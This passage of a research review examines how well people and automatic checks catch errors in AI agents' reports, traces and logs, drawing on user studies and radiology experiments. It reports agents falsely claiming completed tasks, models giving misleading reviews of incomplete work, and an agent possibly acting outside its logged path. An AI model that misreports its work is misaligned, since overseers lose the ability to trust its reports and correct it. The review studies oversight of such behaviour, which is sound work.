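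Not every automatic checker works this well. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to judge whether the log supported a claim, then had a person judge 99 of the same claims. The two agreed on only 56 percent. The model accepted 67 percent of the claims and the person 36 percent, so the researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. Developers should compare such a checker with human judgements before using it, because a lenient one would accept false claims.

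A program that can test the outcome directly doesn't need to interpret the report. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) compared two ways of deciding whether an agent had completed a task. Accepting the agent's report gave 21 false completions in 56 trials (38 percent), while checking the state of the system when the report arrived gave one (2 percent). When the system had a fault, false completions fell from 37 of 56 to none. Of the 21 false reports, 20 came from agents that had read something back from the system first, so telling agents to check their work may not be enough. The same kind of test would have caught the false "Done", since a program can look up whether a pull request contains a particular change.

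Training has had less success so far. Smyth and colleagues suggest that agents may overclaim because training rewards reports that look successful, though they didn't test this. OpenAI had already tried to reduce false claims by giving models impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, and 93.6 percent of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were still misleading.

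### When the log is incomplete

Comparing a report with the log works only if the log is complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes a case where an agent's signed log passes every integrity check and lists three emails, but the mail server's records show four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. According to the paper, those records can't show which of these happened. To check actions that affect other systems, an auditor therefore needs those systems' records as well as the log.

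*ClaimReceipt* (2026) argues for deciding in advance what the record should cover, so that gaps are visible. OverclaimBench could detect unread files because the folder defined the full set of files to read. A hospital could do the same by listing the scans and checks that each report requires. The harness, rather than the model, could then write the coverage statement, including lines such as "Last year's scan: not opened".

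## Whether people find errors by reading traces

A log can protect a patient only if somebody reads it and notices what is wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people do this in three studies of twelve participants each. All the participants worked for a large technology company and had some experience with agents. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser. Its ordinary trace shows the plan, a description of each action, a summary of each group of actions, and screenshots.

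### Wrong results that readers accepted

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time and could step in whenever they liked. The result was wrong in one of nine attempts to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, five of ten attempts to list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and ten of twelve attempts to calculate what a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

These are failures of the person and the agent together, so they don't measure how often people overlook a visible error. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of those three got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Two participants noticed this, one because the agent prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at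 the time.

In the failed pizza order, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed the trace's statement that the cart contained three items, but it contained only two. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people use three other agents and found that such mismatches were the most frequent agent error. In one travel booking, the list of actions included "click July 4th", but the screenshot showed 9 July. Readers who rely on the agent's descriptions can't catch such errors, even if the screenshots are one click away.

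In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, many participants looked mainly at the final answer, and some opened the trace only if something seemed wrong. One participant noticed that the agent wasn't using an aquarium's official website but decided to trust the result anyway.

### Flowcharts, citations and checklists

For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand:

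- a *flowchart* of the agent's actions, with links to screenshots
- a *citation* summary, which explains the answer in a short text whose phrases link to screenshots
- a *specification*, which lists the requirements the answer has to meet and the assumptions the agent made, such as that a family buying a museum membership won't bring guests

Twelve participants, eight of them from the first study, judged whether finished answers were correct, with the full trace always available. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

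| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | All answers judged correctly | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 20 of 35 | 391 |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 22 of 35 | 390 |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 27 of 35 | 525 |

Readers found the most errors with the specification, but each design had its own three tasks, so the specification's tasks may have been easier. Readers using the specification also took longer and went back to the full trace more often (eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations), so they may have found more errors because they checked more.

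Participants liked the full trace least on average. But when the researchers asked eight of them which display would best help them check an answer, the full trace ranked first.

### When the steps look reasonable

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable". Others accepted the answer because the display contained evidence for each requirement they could think of.

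A sensible plan is weak evidence of a correct answer because a single step can fail. In the aquarium task, the right method is to look up the prices and compare the cost of annual passes with that of daily tickets for four visits. An agent can follow this plan but guess one of the prices, and a flowchart can make the guess look like a successful lookup. In the effusion example, a doctor would probably approve of running a classifier, measuring the fluid and then examining one slice, but those steps look just as good when the loading program has swapped left and right.

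The full trace contains the detail that would expose a failed step, but participants found it long and repetitive. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) reports that its participants also struggled to follow long, repetitive reasoning written by language models, and fell back on web searches and their own knowledge.

Leaving out the process didn't solve the problem either, because some participants couldn't tell how the items in the specification fitted into the run. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that readers need an overview that leads them to the relevant details, including what the agent looked for and didn't find.

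### A faster interface that caught no more errors

The interface built for the third study linked each requirement and assumption to the matching text and screenshots in the full trace. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

The researchers report the differences as *Hedges' g*, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations:

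*g* = *J* × (average with new interface − average with ordinary trace) / *s*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the individual scores, and *J* is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for the fact that small samples tend to exaggerate the effect. For example, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7. When they missed an error, their average confidence was 3.64 with the ordinary trace and 4.82 with the new interface. The difference is 1.18, *s* is about 1.35 and *J* is about 0.96, so *g* is about 0.85. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

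| Outcome | Ordinary trace | New interface | *g* | 95% interval for *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when they found an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when they missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The new interface didn't help participants catch more errors. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The whole difference in accuracy came from two correct answers that participants rejected when using the ordinary trace.

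The other two effects are uncertain. The interval for time includes zero, so the interface may not have made people faster. The interval for confidence only just excludes zero, and it is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the answers as independent although some came from the same person.

With 24 wrong answers per display, a study can reliably detect only a very large improvement, such as a rise from 54 percent of errors caught to almost 90 percent. The result therefore rules out a benefit of that size, but there could still be a smaller, useful one. Many participants also did the task themselves in the browser, which may have hidden a difference between the displays.

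The rise in confidence may have come from the new interface's green ticks, which the researchers suspect reassured people. The interface put a tick next to each requirement that the agent's trace described as met, even if the trace was wrong. A tick would be better evidence if it came from the harness or a separate check instead of the agent's own account.

### Displays that did help

Displaying traces differently can help people answer some questions about them more accurately. In *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026), 20 people answered multiple-choice questions about ten traces from coding agents. They read half of the traces as plain logs and half in VibeTrace, which draws each run as a branching diagram and highlights errors in red. They got 95 percent of the questions right with VibeTrace and 76 percent with the logs, and took 44 seconds per question with VibeTrace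 and 100 with the logs.

These readers had an easier job than Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants. They answered questions about what had happened in a trace, where an error was, or what had caused it, whereas a doctor has to decide whether there is an error at all. Also, software can add a red mark only where it has detected a failure, so the mark would help a doctor notice that a segmentation program had crashed, but not that it had produced a plausible but wrong volume.

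People sometimes prefer a display that is less useful for checking. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had 50 people look for planted errors in a language model's reasoning, which was laid out in six ways. With plain step-by-step reasoning, participants located 95.5 percent of the errors and raised false alarms on 7.7 percent of the correct examples. When the model wrote a plan before carrying it out, they located 57.1 percent of the errors and raised false alarms on 19.2 percent of the correct examples.

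The percentages probably correspond to 21 of 22 errors and 12 of 21, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The false alarms probably correspond to 2 and 5 of 26 correct examples, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The planned version was the most popular, but only by 13 votes to 11. Still, its poor result fits the idea that a sensible plan distracts readers from a mistake in carrying it out.

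### Checking while the agent works

Readers may do better if they check each step as it happens instead of reviewing a finished run. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues tested this in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) with PISTA, an Excel agent that pauses after each important change, explains it, shows the formula and lets the user edit that step alone. Sixteen people completed one task with PISTA and another with a version that made all its changes at once and then summarised them.

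Participants understood PISTA's work better. When asked what the agent had done and why, they made an average of 4.38 relevant points, compared with 2.94 for the other version (*p* = 0.015). But they completed about the same share of the task with either version (53 and 50 percent), and the number of problems detected per session, including those the tool flagged itself, rose only from 1.75 to 2.12.

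The researchers conclude that users caught errors they would have missed in a later review. Several participants said so in interviews, but the counts only weakly support this conclusion. One participant trusted PISTA enough that they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". If people check less because they can follow each step, some of the benefit disappears.

Pausing at every step also takes time, so Zhou and colleagues calculated when a pause is worth it. An agent that gets each step right 90 percent of the time has a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) of getting ten in a row right. If step 2 is wrong, the agent has to redo nine steps if the user checks only at the end, but four if the user checks after step 5. Their model places pauses to minimise the expected total time, given how long it takes to confirm a result, find the faulty step and redo the work.

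In a test with 48 people on simulated shopping, image-editing and cooking-game tasks, pausing to check at selected points cut the average time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, or 13.5 percent, compared with checking only at the end. Pauses reduced the time by about 29 percent when the error came early and 2 percent when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5 percent when the error came late. Thirty-nine participants preferred the pauses.

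The main study measured time and preference, so it doesn't show whether pauses help people notice more errors. People can still overlook an error at a pause. In the earlier study with eight people, participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also cite a study of four software engineers who became less engaged as a task went on, so people may pay little attention to frequent pauses late in a long run.

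### When checking is worth the time

One of Zhou and colleagues' participants said that if they had to check every step, "I'd rather do it myself". According to Sabouri and colleagues, Vasconcelos and colleagues argue more generally that people rely less on wrong AI output when an explanation makes it easy to check, and tend to accept the output when checking takes more effort than it seems worth.

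A small calculation shows how much the time per step matters. Suppose a trace has *n* steps, each takes *c* minutes to check, and doing the task by hand takes *R* minutes. The agent is wrong with probability *p*. If the reader catches every error and then does the task by hand, the average time is *nc* + *pR*. This is less than *R* only if

*nc* < (1 − *p*)*R*

If a task takes 12 minutes by hand and the agent is wrong 20 percent of the time, checking its work has to take less than 9.6 minutes for the agent to save time.

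| What the reader checks | Steps | Minutes per step | Checking time | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step in a plain log | 24 | 0.5 | 12 | 14.4 |
| Every step in a clearer display | 24 | 0.25 | 6 | 8.4 |
| Only the steps cited for the answer | 6 | 0.5 | 3 | 5.4 |

With only the plain log, the reader would save time by ignoring the agent. Checking only the cited steps is quickest, but it misses contrary evidence elsewhere in the trace. A program could narrow the search by comparing the report with the log and showing the reader which claims don't match.

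Real readers don't catch every error. If they caught 13 of 24, as in the third study above, the average total time with the clearer display would fall from 8.4 to 7.3 minutes because they would redo fewer tasks, but about 9 of every 100 answers would be wrong without anyone noticing. Measuring only time can therefore make careless checking look efficient.

Readers can also accept the answer without checking, which takes no time. In this example, six minutes of checking is worthwhile only if missing an error would be as bad as losing more than about 67 minutes. If the agent were wrong 2 percent of the time instead of 20, the threshold would be over nine hours. As agents improve, people have less reason to read traces for low-stakes tasks such as ordering a pizza, but avoiding a missed finding on a CT scan could still easily justify the time.

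### Clinicians and AI explanations

Clinicians often follow wrong advice that comes without explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

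Visible reasoning might protect against this. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups, which all diagnosed the same 20 cases. One group had no AI help. The others received GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help and 7.2 points more accurate than those given a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

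Better advice may explain much of that 7.2-point gap. GPT-4 was right in 80 percent of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75 percent when it gave only a diagnosis. The reasoning still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for whether the advice was correct. But when the researchers kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect.

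The researchers suggest that reasoning helps physicians recognise bad advice. In support of this, radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30 percent of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning, compared with 63 to 80 percent when it was the first suggestion in a list of diagnoses. But they followed a wrong diagnosis given without reasoning only 25 to 31 percent of the time, so the study gives little reason to think that adding reasoning to an answer makes its errors easier to catch.

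Two studies of radiology models that write out their reasoning measured time and opinions. In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2025), two radiologists read ten X-rays first without AI, then with a list of abnormalities, then with full reasoning and a draft report. Reports on abnormal X-rays took about 2.5 minutes with the full output and 5.5 without AI, and the radiologists felt more confident. But they had already seen each X-ray twice before they got the full output, and they could copy the draft. The study didn't count the errors they caught or missed.

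For NV-Reason-CT, the single-pass CT model, Myronenko and colleagues report an average of 13.13 minutes per report with AI and 26.25 minutes without it. They describe the results as preliminary perceptions and call for separate tests of accuracy and safety.

In *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025), three clinicians used an agent that searches for medical evidence and displays its steps. On cases unlike the agent's training data, they were right 67.3 percent of the time with the agent, 58.7 percent with the language model DeepSeek-R1 and 44.0 percent alone. The gain may have come from better advice rather than from the visible steps. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) compared showing an agent's output during diagnosis with showing it afterwards, and accuracy improved substantially both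 ways. Because that comparison was about timing, it doesn't isolate the value of the trace.

None of these studies gave clinicians the same agent's report with and without its trace. Roschewitz and colleagues measured RadAgent's accuracy and its response to hints but report no reader study, so there is no direct evidence that RadAgent's trace helps radiologists catch its mistakes.

A direct test would have radiologists check the same reports with and without the trace, and would include two kinds of wrong report. In some, the error would be visible in the trace, as when the report describes fluid on the left but the segmentation program marked the right. In others, the report and the trace would agree, for example because the scan was mirrored. The researchers would count the errors caught, the correct findings rejected and the minutes spent. If radiologists caught 54 percent of the errors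 without the trace, reliably detecting a rise to 69 percent would take about 160 wrong reports per condition, and more if each radiologist read many of them.
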